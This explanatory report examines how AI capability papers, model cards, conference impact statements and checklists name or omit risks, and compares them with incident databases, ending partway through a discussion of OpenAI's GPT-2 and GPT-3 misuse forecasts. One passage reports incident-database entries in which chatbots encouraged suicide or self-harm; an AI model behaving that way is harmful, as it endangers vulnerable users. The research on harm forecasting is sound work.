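# Which risks AI capability papers mention, which they leave out, and whether they foresaw the harms that followed

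## What risk sections are and how to judge their predictions

A risk section is the part of a technical document on artificial intelligence (AI) where the authors discuss the harm their work might do. It can be a single sentence or more than a hundred pages, under a heading such as limitations, ethics, broader impact or safety. Capability papers, which are papers and reports that mainly present a new or stronger AI model or method, usually include one. GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in 2019, came with an early and much-discussed example.

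A risk section is also a set of forecasts, whether or not its authors intend it. They name some harms and leave out others, and a few years later reporters, courts and researchers have recorded part of what happened. The result of comparing the forecasts with that record depends heavily on how exact a warning must be to count as correct, and on who keeps the record.

### The documents

The limitations section is the narrowest kind of risk section. It describes how a method fails or where its tests fall short, and it covers harm to people only if a failure leads to it. An ethics statement covers the conduct of the research, such as consent and the handling of personal data. It often also covers misuse, which is the deliberate use of a model for a harmful purpose. A broader-impact statement describes good and bad consequences for society. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required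 one in every paper in 2020.

The case for asking authors about bad consequences goes back to a 2018 proposal, later reissued as *It's Time to Do Something* (2021) by Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues. They complained that computing researchers wrote almost only about benefits, as if doctors wrote up treatments and left out the side effects. They proposed that peer reviewers use their existing power to insist that authors consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", back them with evidence, and put them in a section near the limitations.

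As a lenient first test of what counts as reasonable, Hecht and colleagues suggested that a paper should address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. This test is easy to apply but requires little foresight, because harms already in the news don't need to be predicted. In response to the objection that nobody can foresee every use of a technology, they argued that researchers already make predictions whenever they claim benefits, and that many harms are visible early, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on jobs. They expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, but thought even that was better than saying nothing. They also wanted conferences to keep publishing papers likely to do more harm than good, so the section was meant to inform readers rather than block research.

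The model card dates from the same year. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model, with its intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. The paper's template has nine sections.

| Section | What the authors fill in |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence, contact |
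| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses outside the model's scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and conditions that may change performance |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, estimates of uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, their preparation |
| Training data | The same details if the developer can share them, otherwise a minimum |
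| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, uses that bear on human life, safeguards, risks and harms, especially fraught uses |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, further tests, groups missing from the data |

Under "risks and harms", Mitchell and colleagues ask model developers to state who is likely to be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, or to say that these are unknown. They did not meet this demanding standard in their own two worked examples. The ethics entry for a smile detector notes that the faces belong to celebrities, and the one for a classifier of toxic comments lists the developer's values and a privacy decision. Neither entry identifies anyone who might be harmed. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever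 writes it.

System cards were originally meant to describe a whole product, such as a news feed, that combines several models. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document on all the components, their interactions and their use of data. Meta, the researchers' employer, presented the idea to the public in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). Leading companies now commonly use the name for reports on their latest releases, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). That paper defines system cards as descriptions of an AI system's properties and risks, and notes that many people call the same documents model cards. A current system card is usually long and covers risks, safety tests and safeguards. It may also refer to the company's safety framework, a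 published policy that lists the severe risks the company tracks and what it will do at set thresholds.

Any of these documents is a release report if a developer publishes it when releasing a model. A document's title is a poor guide to its contents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have adopted model cards and system cards unevenly, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

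### A common list of risks

Showing that a paper left out a risk requires a list of the risks it could have included, which researchers call a taxonomy. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), an influential taxonomy from the AI company DeepMind, sorts 21 risks into six areas and marks each as "observed" or "anticipated". It excludes harms from training (such as the working conditions of people who label data), risks that depend on capabilities several years away, and models that combine language with images. Weidinger and colleagues also expected to have missed risks that only time would reveal.

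*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The team adapted DeepMind's taxonomy to cover them all, ending with seven domains and 24 subdomains. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that the main addition is a seventh domain for failures and dangers of the AI system itself.

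| MIT domain | Some of its subdomains | Closest DeepMind area |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance across groups | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity |
| 2. Privacy and security | Leaks of personal information; attacks on AI systems | Information hazards |
| 3. Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality | Misinformation harms |
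| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud | Malicious uses |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency | Human-computer interaction harms |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Worse jobs; devaluation of human work; energy use | Automation, access and environmental harms |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's; unreliability; risks among many AI agents | None |

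A paper that omits risks on this list is not necessarily at fault. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework touched on only 8 of the 24 subdomains, even though the frameworks were written specifically to list risks. Only 7% included risks from interacting AI agents. The repository also doesn't rate likelihood or severity, so readers can use it to see that a paper on image generation left out fraud, but not how much that omission matters. Judging a 2019 paper by categories that researchers settled on years later also involves some hindsight.

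### Records of harm

The main sources on what happened afterwards are incident databases, which are public collections of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. They are modeled on aviation, where airlines and regulators record past failures so that the industry does not repeat them. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database to help AI developers learn from past failures in the same way. The database then held more than 1,000 reports, several of which may concern the same incident.

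*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI Incident Database with the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The database accepts any alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Contributors submit material, mostly news articles, and human editors sort it. At the time of the comparison, 5,866 submissions had yielded 1,460 incidents, and 123 named people had sent 4,932 of those submissions. The OECD monitor uses language models to classify clusters of articles from a news platform. It listed 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, also relies heavily on the press.

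None of these totals is a count of harms. The OECD software groups articles within a four-day window, so two articles on the same event that appear a week apart may become two incidents. But a single entry can also represent thousands of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. They estimated that those entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

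### The score

The first step is to classify each risk using the document alone. The document's authors either named the risk (mentioned it in words), tested it (measured it and published the result) or omitted it. The second step is to check the later record. A harm that later occurred is a hit if the authors named or tested it and a miss if they omitted it. A named or tested harm with no clear record so far is an open warning.

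A warning is unresolved, with "no clear record", if a search finds no matching harm or if nobody can establish what part an AI system played in an event. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, treats uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of a harm as unavoidable.

Suppose a company publishes a paper on a model that can copy a voice from a ten-second recording. The authors write that criminals may call elderly people in a relative's voice and ask for money. They publish error rates for a dozen accents and warn that poor copies could shut some speakers out of services built on the model. They add that the technology "could be misused". They don't mention voice actors. Two years later, the databases contain police reports of such calls and a court case in which actors showed that a studio had replaced them with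 copies of their own voices. Nobody has recorded harm to speakers with particular accents.

The paper names the fraud, which counts as a hit. It also tests the accent problem, which counts as an open warning. It omits the actors' loss of work, which belongs in the sixth MIT domain, and this counts as a miss. The remark that the technology could be misused is true but gets no credit.

### How a score can mislead

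A warning that a tool "could be misused" gets no credit as a prediction because it is almost impossible to get wrong. People with bad intentions end up using almost any widely used tool, so any later crime committed with it would count as a correct prediction.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of this effect in a neighbouring field, corporate risk disclosure. It compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed in filings with the US securities regulator. An incident was "covered" if the company had disclosed that type of risk both before and after it, and "missed" if it had done so at neither time. Companies missed 50% of incidents when risks were sorted into the 24 MIT subdomains, 42% when they were sorted into the seven broad domains, and 26% when a mention of any AI harm counted as a warning of every AI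 harm. The disclosures were the same in all three calculations, and only the matching rule changed. Even the strictest rule was generous, because almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

A prediction counts only if it states who does what to whom. In an accident, the "who" may be the system itself, as when a medical chatbot gives patients the wrong dose. Mengesha and colleagues phrase their monitoring questions more precisely, as "Among [subjects] that [are exposed], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" For the invented voice model, the question might be how many people over 70 who receive telephone calls lose money to a copied voice each year. That precision is useful for counting harms but too much to require of a forecast, because, as Allmendinger and colleagues argue, a warning written in advance can name the kind of harm but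 not the incident.

A good warning may prevent the harm it names, so an open warning is not necessarily a false alarm. Weidinger and colleagues hoped for this kind of prevention when they built their taxonomy to guide action on problems that people could identify in advance. If the voice company had responded to its own warning by blocking copies made without the speaker's consent, and the fraud had never happened, the warning would still count as an "open warning", just as a baseless fear would.

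Some evidence suggests that publicity reduces harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records, and another study in which AI companies narrowed their systems' error gaps after an outside audit exposed them. The toxic-comment classifier in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* is a similar case. Its first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its developers made later versions more even-handed, but users had already run into the bias. All three cases involved correcting failures that had already occurred. None shows that a warning in a capability paper prevented a harm, and a warning should get credit for prevention only when there is evidence that developers adopted a particular safeguard because of it.

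Incident databases also capture some kinds of harm more readily than others. Before a harm appears in one, someone has to detect it, recognise AI as a cause, write it down and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as a funnel whose biases multiply. A shocking reply from an American chatbot is easily recorded, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably never is.

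Incident databases are worst at capturing slow harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) attributes this partly to how the databases it used define an incident. They treat it as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it should be "sudden", which makes a gradual loss of creative work or critical thinking hard to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says growing dependency and subtle persuasion are likely undercounted for the same reason. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says databases also tend to omit harms that nobody has yet described clearly, and notes that the AI Incident Database draws almost exclusively on media reports in English.

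This biases the counts of both hits and misses. A paper that warns of telephone fraud has a good chance of scoring a hit, while one that warns that people will slowly lose a skill may never score one. A paper that leaves out the slow harm is equally unlikely to be given a miss. For slow harms, the databases give at best a lower bound, and a fair judgement needs other evidence, such as surveys, court filings, health statistics or companies' own data on how people use their products. If nobody has collected such evidence, the warning can't yet be scored.

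## The NeurIPS 2020 statements and the checklists that replaced them

In 2020, NeurIPS required a broader-impact statement in every paper. The 1,898 papers it accepted that year show what researchers across machine learning write about harm when they have to. A year later the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist, and the main language technology conferences have since adopted a similar one.

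Most of these papers present methods or theorems rather than finished models, so their warnings are hard to check against incident databases. The papers are more useful as evidence of which risks researchers think of, which ones they skip, and how much a rule can change this.

### The 2020 rule

In the call for papers, the NeurIPS 2020 organisers asked authors to include a statement on their work's ethical aspects and future consequences for society, and to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes" (quoted at the time in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*). The statement did not count towards the page limit.

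The organisers were unclear about whether a bad statement could get a paper rejected. In the call for papers, they reserved the right to reject a submission on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality. In their answers to authors' questions, they promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but they also asked reviewers to check that authors had addressed broader impact adequately. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, writing on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, guessed that the promise might protect sound and reasonably ethical work with a badly written statement. Brent Hecht, whose advice the organisers recommended to authors, thought reviewers should not judge a submission's impacts at all.

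Ethical concerns affected very few acceptance decisions. Of more than 9,400 submissions, 13 with strong technical reviews went to a panel of ethics advisers. The chairs rejected four of them and accepted seven on conditions, requiring some to rewrite their broader-impact sections.

Authors could also opt out. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) quotes the official paper template: "If authors believe this is not applicable to them, authors can simply state this." In their answers to questions, the organisers also allowed this for work that was very theoretical, or so general that the researchers foresaw no particular application. The exemption for general work could cover a general-purpose language model, which has no particular application because people can use it for almost anything. OpenAI, which presented GPT-3 at the same conference, could arguably have claimed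 this exemption, but it wrote the longest statement of the year, at 4,337 words.

### What the authors wrote

The typical statement was one short paragraph. Ashurst and colleagues extracted the statement from every accepted paper and found a mean length of 169 words and a median of 138. The shortest were just two words, "Not applicable".

Ashurst and colleagues found that about 10% of authors opted out of the impact statement requirement. They treated any statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones individually. They classed 185 papers as opt-outs, but 45 of those were judgement calls, for instance where authors called the requirement inapplicable and then mentioned a real-world use. The rate is between 7% and 11%, depending on how one counts the ambiguous cases.

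The field of research mattered much more than the country or the employer. A quarter of theory papers and 24% of optimisation papers opted out, compared with 2% of applications papers and 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Statement length also varied among the applied papers. Statements on language processing averaged 223 words, even excluding GPT-3's, while those on computer vision averaged 166, slightly less than the conference as a whole. The shorter computer vision statements are surprising because the field is behind face recognition and much of video surveillance, which gave researchers plenty to discuss.

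Ashurst and colleagues tested whether the statements dwelt on benefits by counting synonyms of four words, excluding any that were negated. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", with 1.3 of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". One statement in five had no synonym of "negative". The method is a crude proxy, as they acknowledge, because a sentence about helping hospitals, or about helping the police to track protesters, may contain none of the counted words. But people who read the statements also found that they leaned towards benefits. Some authors left out negative effects, mentioned them only in passing or declared that there were none.

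Nanayakkara and colleagues read the statements most closely, coding a sample of 300 by hand. Ashurst and colleagues report that 24% of the sample mentioned bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% labour.

These percentages show which topics authors raised, not how often they admitted dangers, because Nanayakkara and colleagues recorded areas of impact whether good or bad. A paper on a technique that protects patients' records and a paper on one that exposes them would both count under privacy, and a mention of robustness may well describe a benefit.

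That makes the low numbers more informative than the high ones. Nobody can tell from the 24% how many statements warned of bias. But if labour came up in only 6% of statements, at most about 18 of the 300 warned about jobs, and the other 280 or so omitted the risk. Likewise, at most about 30 warned of environmental damage.

### Two hours, no examples

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, asked researchers how they had written their broader impact statements. Of the 50 respondents, 37 had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Thirty-one of the 37 wrote the statement with no help from anyone but their co-authors. The vast majority spent less than two hours on it, and nearly half spent less than one.

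More than three quarters of these respondents thought the statements had played no part in the decision on their paper, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. Sixteen of the 37 nevertheless felt confident that their own statement was adequate. The sample is small and was recruited through mailing lists, chat channels and social media, so it may overrepresent people with strong opinions. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels". Others valued the exercise because it made them think about the effects of their research.

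The complaint about fiction is close to a serious argument by David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, who held that nobody can predict the social consequences of a technology early in its life. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) cite this principle in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*. If Collingridge was right, the paper that introduces a method is the worst place to ask for a forecast, although a warning would be most useful there. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, however, conjecture that researchers often miss harms because of "failures of imagination", a phrase they take from the writer Arthur C. Clarke, and they ask what might help people to imagine more.

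Ashurst and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers have an incentive to dwell on minor risks, or on risks that do not threaten their own interests or those of their organisation. About 38% of the 2020 papers had at least one author from industry.

These explanations call for different remedies. Authors who can't think of a harm may need examples, which 92% of respondents in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey said would have helped them most. Those who would rather not mention a harm need a reason to do so, such as a reviewer who will notice the omission. NeurIPS's next rule did more to provide examples than to give authors a reason to mention harms.

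### The checklist at NeurIPS

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, the programme chairs for NeurIPS 2021, explained the change in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021). They had concluded from a survey of the 2020 authors that people wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. Authors no longer had to write a separate section, but they had to answer a list of questions on reproducibility, research ethics and social impact, including whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society.

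This time the chairs gave examples: disinformation, surveillance, the environmental cost of training huge models, unfairness, and threats to privacy and security. They also dropped the request for positive effects, which had given authors an easy way to fill the space. But authors could still answer "no". The chairs told reviewers to reward authors who were open about negative effects, but did not tell them to penalise those who said nothing.

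The discussion also now counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give priority to social impact, but authors could still use the extra page for another experiment.

Many NeurIPS papers apparently left out a discussion of societal impact in 2021. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched that year's accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. In 2020, about 90% of papers had contained at least an attempt at one. The search could have missed discussions that used other wording, but Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the papers without a match and found no discussion in any of them.

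The authors who did write something had chosen to, so one might expect better statements. Liu and colleagues read 231 of them closely:

- 36% focused on positive effects, although the chairs had asked about negative ones.
- 14% mentioned malicious users, often with the same few examples of deepfakes, fake news and surveillance.
- 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and only five papers put one into practice.

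Many authors left the risks of their work for others to address. Some told practitioners to take "care" without saying over what. Others argued that their paper only shared the problems of its subfield. One paper on clustering (sorting data into groups) says that such methods in general raise issues of fairness and privacy, and that its own method is not expected to add new ones. That may well be true, but it identifies no specific harm that anyone could later look for.

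Ethics reviewers sometimes named who might use a method and on whom, which most authors did not do. NeurIPS let technical reviewers flag a paper for a separate ethics review, and Liu and colleagues examined all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. One reviewer of a paper on voice conversion warned that white supremacists might use the technique to abuse and harass people. Another, reviewing a method for identifying individuals from a handful of their decisions, expected marketers and law enforcement to take an interest. Two thirds of the ethics reviews recommended adding material to the paper, and authors who replied were generally willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions.

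The ethics reviews also had weaknesses. Authors knew their technical scores before the ethics reviews arrived, and the reviews of another 215 papers, which NeurIPS rejected, remain private. Reviewers could also let a risk pass because it was common, reasoning that would excuse every paper in a field that shares the risk. One wrote that the potential for malicious use of a type of image generator was not unique to the paper and should not prevent its acceptance.

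The rules have changed little since. Under the conference's 2026 handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors must complete the checklist but need not include a broader-impacts section. They should consider negative effects and may discuss them anywhere within the page limit. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" answer is typically not a reason to reject a paper, but it rejects papers without a checklist before review.

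The conference's code of ethics now lists eight areas of concern: safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias and fairness. Unlike the MIT taxonomy, it has no entry for lost or degraded work or for people's overreliance on AI systems, so an author who uses the list as a prompt will find neither there.

*CausalFlow* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosing and repairing failures in AI agents, is a recent example of how researchers answer the checklist. The paper reproduces the checklist with its instructions, under which "N/A" means that the work has no effect on society, and authors who answer "N/A" or "no" should explain why. The researchers pointed to a short impact statement, where they listed benefits for education, programming and healthcare and named one danger, that someone might use a systematic analysis of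 failures to find a system's weak points. The warning is reasonable and more specific than "could be misused".

As of 2025, ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, gave authors an extra page for an impact statement so that they wouldn't have to cut results to make room, according to *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025).

### What authors tick

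For years, only reviewers and organisers could see most completed checklists in language research. At EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on natural-language processing (NLP), the organisers began to publish each accepted paper's answers as an appendix. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), had announced the change in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Its checklist draws largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist.

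In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 73,922 checklist responses from 3,214 papers. They used a language model to extract the ticks and justifications, then compared 71 of the checklists with the originals by hand and found three errors among 2,911 items. The data are probably sound, but the two headline results need more careful interpretation.

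The first figure, that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social effects of their work, comes from one question, "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?", and covers only the 1,809 main-track papers. It apparently combines "no" and "N/A" answers, since 53% is roughly 960 papers and Jinnath and Zhao count only 223 justifications for a "no". If the figure covers everyone who did not tick "yes", about 12% of authors answered "no" and about 41% answered "N/A".

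"Dismissed" is a harsh word for some of these authors, since "not applicable" may be the right answer for a study of verb endings in medieval manuscripts. A "no" means only that the paper doesn't discuss risks, though Jinnath and Zhao sometimes imply that it amounts to a claim that the work is safe. Some authors also ticked "yes" but cited a limitations section that covered only technical matters, so the share of papers with a real discussion of harm to people is probably lower than the 47% marked "yes".

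The second headline result is that 44.9% of the justifications for a "no" were poor, meaning that the author wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. The percentage is based on 2,074 "no" answers to all the questions on the main-track checklist, many of which concern matters such as software licences, error bars or annotators' pay. Jinnath and Zhao concede that a good reason can fit into ten words, so the figure is a better measure of how short the justifications were than of bad faith.

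When authors answered "no" to the question about risks, 17.1% left the justification blank, the highest rate for any question. The rate was 3.1% for the question about whether they had given details of their use of AI assistants, such as ChatGPT.

Haste explains part of this. In 281 main-track checklists (15.5%, though the abstract gives 6%), the answers contradicted each other. An author might say they had not used or created any data or software, then say they had documented it. None of the contradictions involved the question on risks, which has no parent question to contradict, but people who fill in a form this carelessly probably didn't think long about its hardest question.

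### Statements in language and music research

A ticked box on a checklist doesn't show which risks an author had in mind, so finding out requires reading written statements. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) presents EthiCon, a corpus of 1,580 statements of ethical concern from papers in the ACL's archive. It also reports a survey of 200 people, used to compare researchers' concerns with those of the general public and professionals in the field, and identifies gaps between the researchers' concerns and existing taxonomies. Analysis can't remove the bias in a corpus like this, which includes statements only from researchers who had something to say about ethics.

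Barnett and colleagues avoided that problem in AI music research by also counting papers without an ethics statement. ISMIR, the main conference on music information retrieval, offers authors an optional extra page for ethics, but only 37 of its 133 papers used it in 2024. The statements averaged 169 words, the same as at NeurIPS in 2020. Eight of them contained little more than a note that an ethics board had approved the study, a statement that the authors saw no problem, or the source of the data. The other 29 discussed possible harm.

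Barnett and colleagues then examined 25 prominent papers on music generation from the previous five years, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen had an ethics section. The table compares what the two groups raised.

| Topic | ISMIR 2024 (29 statements) | Prominent papers (13 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | 13 (45%) | 2 (15%) |
| Loss of work for musicians and others | 8 (28%) | 7 (54%) |
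| Unspecified bias | 7 (24%) | 6 (46%) |
| Imitation of a person's voice | 5 (17%) | 2 (15%) |
| Climate or environment | 3 (10%) | 0 |

The groups are small and ISMIR covers much more than music generation, so most of the differences may be noise. The difference on copyright is harder to dismiss, because the prominent papers are the ones that present large generative models trained on other people's recordings. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of even acknowledging the issue. Moûsai discloses that roughly 50,000 songs were scraped from Spotify, and its ethics section defends this as exempt from copyright infringement. VampNet was trained on hundreds of thousands of scraped songs and has no ethics section.

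These omissions are hard to attribute to a lack of imagination, since almost half of the ISMIR authors who discussed harm thought of copyright, in as little space and with no more guidance. More encouragingly, labour appeared in 6% of the NeurIPS sample but in over half of the prominent music papers with an ethics section, probably because it is easy to see whose work a music generator might replace.

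Authors at a third music conference, NIME, kept closely to the wording of the request. The conference, which covers new musical instruments and interfaces, requires an ethics statement and asks for information on funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare. Of 50 papers on AI from 2024 and 2025, 49 complied. Most of their statements were a paragraph on funding, conflicts of interest and consent, and few went further.

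| Venue | What authors had to do | Papers that complied or discussed harm |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Write a statement on good and bad effects, or state that it did not apply | 90% of 1,898 wrote one |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Answer a checklist; discussion in the paper optional | 33% of 2,334 discussed social impact |
| ISMIR 2024 | Nothing; extra page available | 28% of 133 wrote a statement |
| NIME 2024 and 2025 | Write a statement on the conduct of the research | 98% of 50 papers on AI wrote one |
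| EMNLP 2025, main track | Answer a checklist, later public | 47% of 1,809 ticked "yes" on risks |

These researchers counted different things in different fields, so a gap of five or ten points between two rows means nothing, but the gap between a third of papers and nine tenths is too big to explain that way. Nearly all authors write a statement when organisers require one, but most write nothing when it is optional. The content depends much more on the question organisers ask than on whether they require a statement, and no rule at any of these venues reliably produced warnings that name a victim and a cause.

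### The case for the requirement

Defenders of the 2020 rule can fairly reply that it never had a proper trial. It ran for only one year, the official guidance was thin, and some authors apparently confused the new section with the "broader impacts" part of a grant application, which is meant to advertise benefits. In *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, an unofficial handbook for that year's authors, Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues had hoped that repeated practice would build the field's expertise in governing technology, which would have taken more than one round of submissions.

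The 2021 figures do not refute this argument, because the chairs gave authors better guidance and stopped requiring a statement at the same time. Neither year tested good examples together with a compulsory statement. Barnett and colleagues want to try that combination at audio conferences, with good statements from earlier years included in the call for papers as examples. They also urge NeurIPS to reconsider its "long and tedious checklist", which they think does not reach a paper's readers.

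The rule also had some successes. The statements had no length limit, and a few authors wrote extensively about the problems they had found. The GPT-3 paper discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and credited the people who worked on the threat analysis. Even among theorists, whom the organisers had practically invited to decline, three quarters wrote something.

The exemption is easiest to justify for theoretical work. A proof that an algorithm converges faster may end up being used in a hearing aid or a missile, and its author is poorly placed to know which. Forcing that author to speculate produces the boilerplate that critics complain about. But only about 80 of the 185 opt-outs in 2020 came from theory and optimisation. Some of the other hundred or so were surely theoretical too, under labels such as algorithms or probabilistic methods. The rest came from papers with a foreseeable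 application, which the exemption was not meant to cover.

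## GPT-2, GPT-3 and Codex: expected misuse and observed misuse

OpenAI presented GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and Codex, a model that writes computer code, in 2021. It published a wider account of possible harms each time. In 2022 its staff compared the misuse they had expected of these models with the misuse they had detected.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

GPT-2 continues any text that a user gives it. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, but on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were reasonable.

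In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI described four possible malicious uses of GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. It therefore held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), along with the dataset and the training code. The version it published was 8% of that size, according to MIT Technology Review.

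The list is more specific than saying the model "could be misused", because it describes what people would do with the model, though not who would do it or to whom. It leaves out student cheating and job losses. OpenAI mentioned that GPT-2 sometimes got facts about the world wrong, such as by describing fires under water, but treated this as a flaw in the writing rather than a danger to readers who might believe it.

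OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build the same model, so the decision could only buy time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, lists the purposes of the delay as testing for bias, preparing for misuse and letting society adapt.

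Researchers immediately disagreed about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* urged the company to publish it, and described media coverage of AI research that was "too dangerous to release". *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, also in The Gradient, opposed full release. Critics had compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which also made fakes possible. The essay replied that fakes had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published a day after the announcement, set out the case for release without claiming to settle the question.

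OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with a version of 355 million parameters in May, one of 774 million in August and the full model in November. It gave selected partners the larger versions early. With the final release, OpenAI published what it and its partners had learned:

- People gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one.
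- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They did so for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions.
- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low for a detector used alone.
- OpenAI had seen people discuss GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

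The lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence against the original fears than it looks. For nine months the public had only the smaller versions, which OpenAI considered less dangerous, and OpenAI reported the finding when it released the full model. It also conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. OpenAI said the small increase in credibility score from one version to the next, from 6.72 to 6.91, made it more inclined to release the full model, but any staged release splits one large increase into several small ones.

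Holding a model back also works only while others do the same. Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. It describes how staged release depended on coordination and how an undergraduate set out to reproduce GPT-2. By November other developers had published larger language models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release four years later.

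### GPT-3 and the longest statement of 2020

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could perform many new tasks when given a few examples. The 4,337-word impact statement in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) is mainly about harms. The researchers explained that they wanted to encourage work on these harms and didn't necessarily expect them to outweigh the benefits.

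The list of contributions at the end of the paper helps explain the length. Ariel Herbert-Voss analysed the threat of malicious use, Sandhini Agarwal ran the tests for bias, and Gretchen Krueger edited the policy sections and probed them for weaknesses. Jack Clark led the work on ethical impacts. Herbert-Voss and Krueger have no other contributions listed.

The potential misuses Brown and colleagues listed were misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and "social engineering pretexting" (inventing a false story to win someone's trust). They reasoned that the need for people who could write well enough had limited these activities, and that a good text generator would remove that limit.

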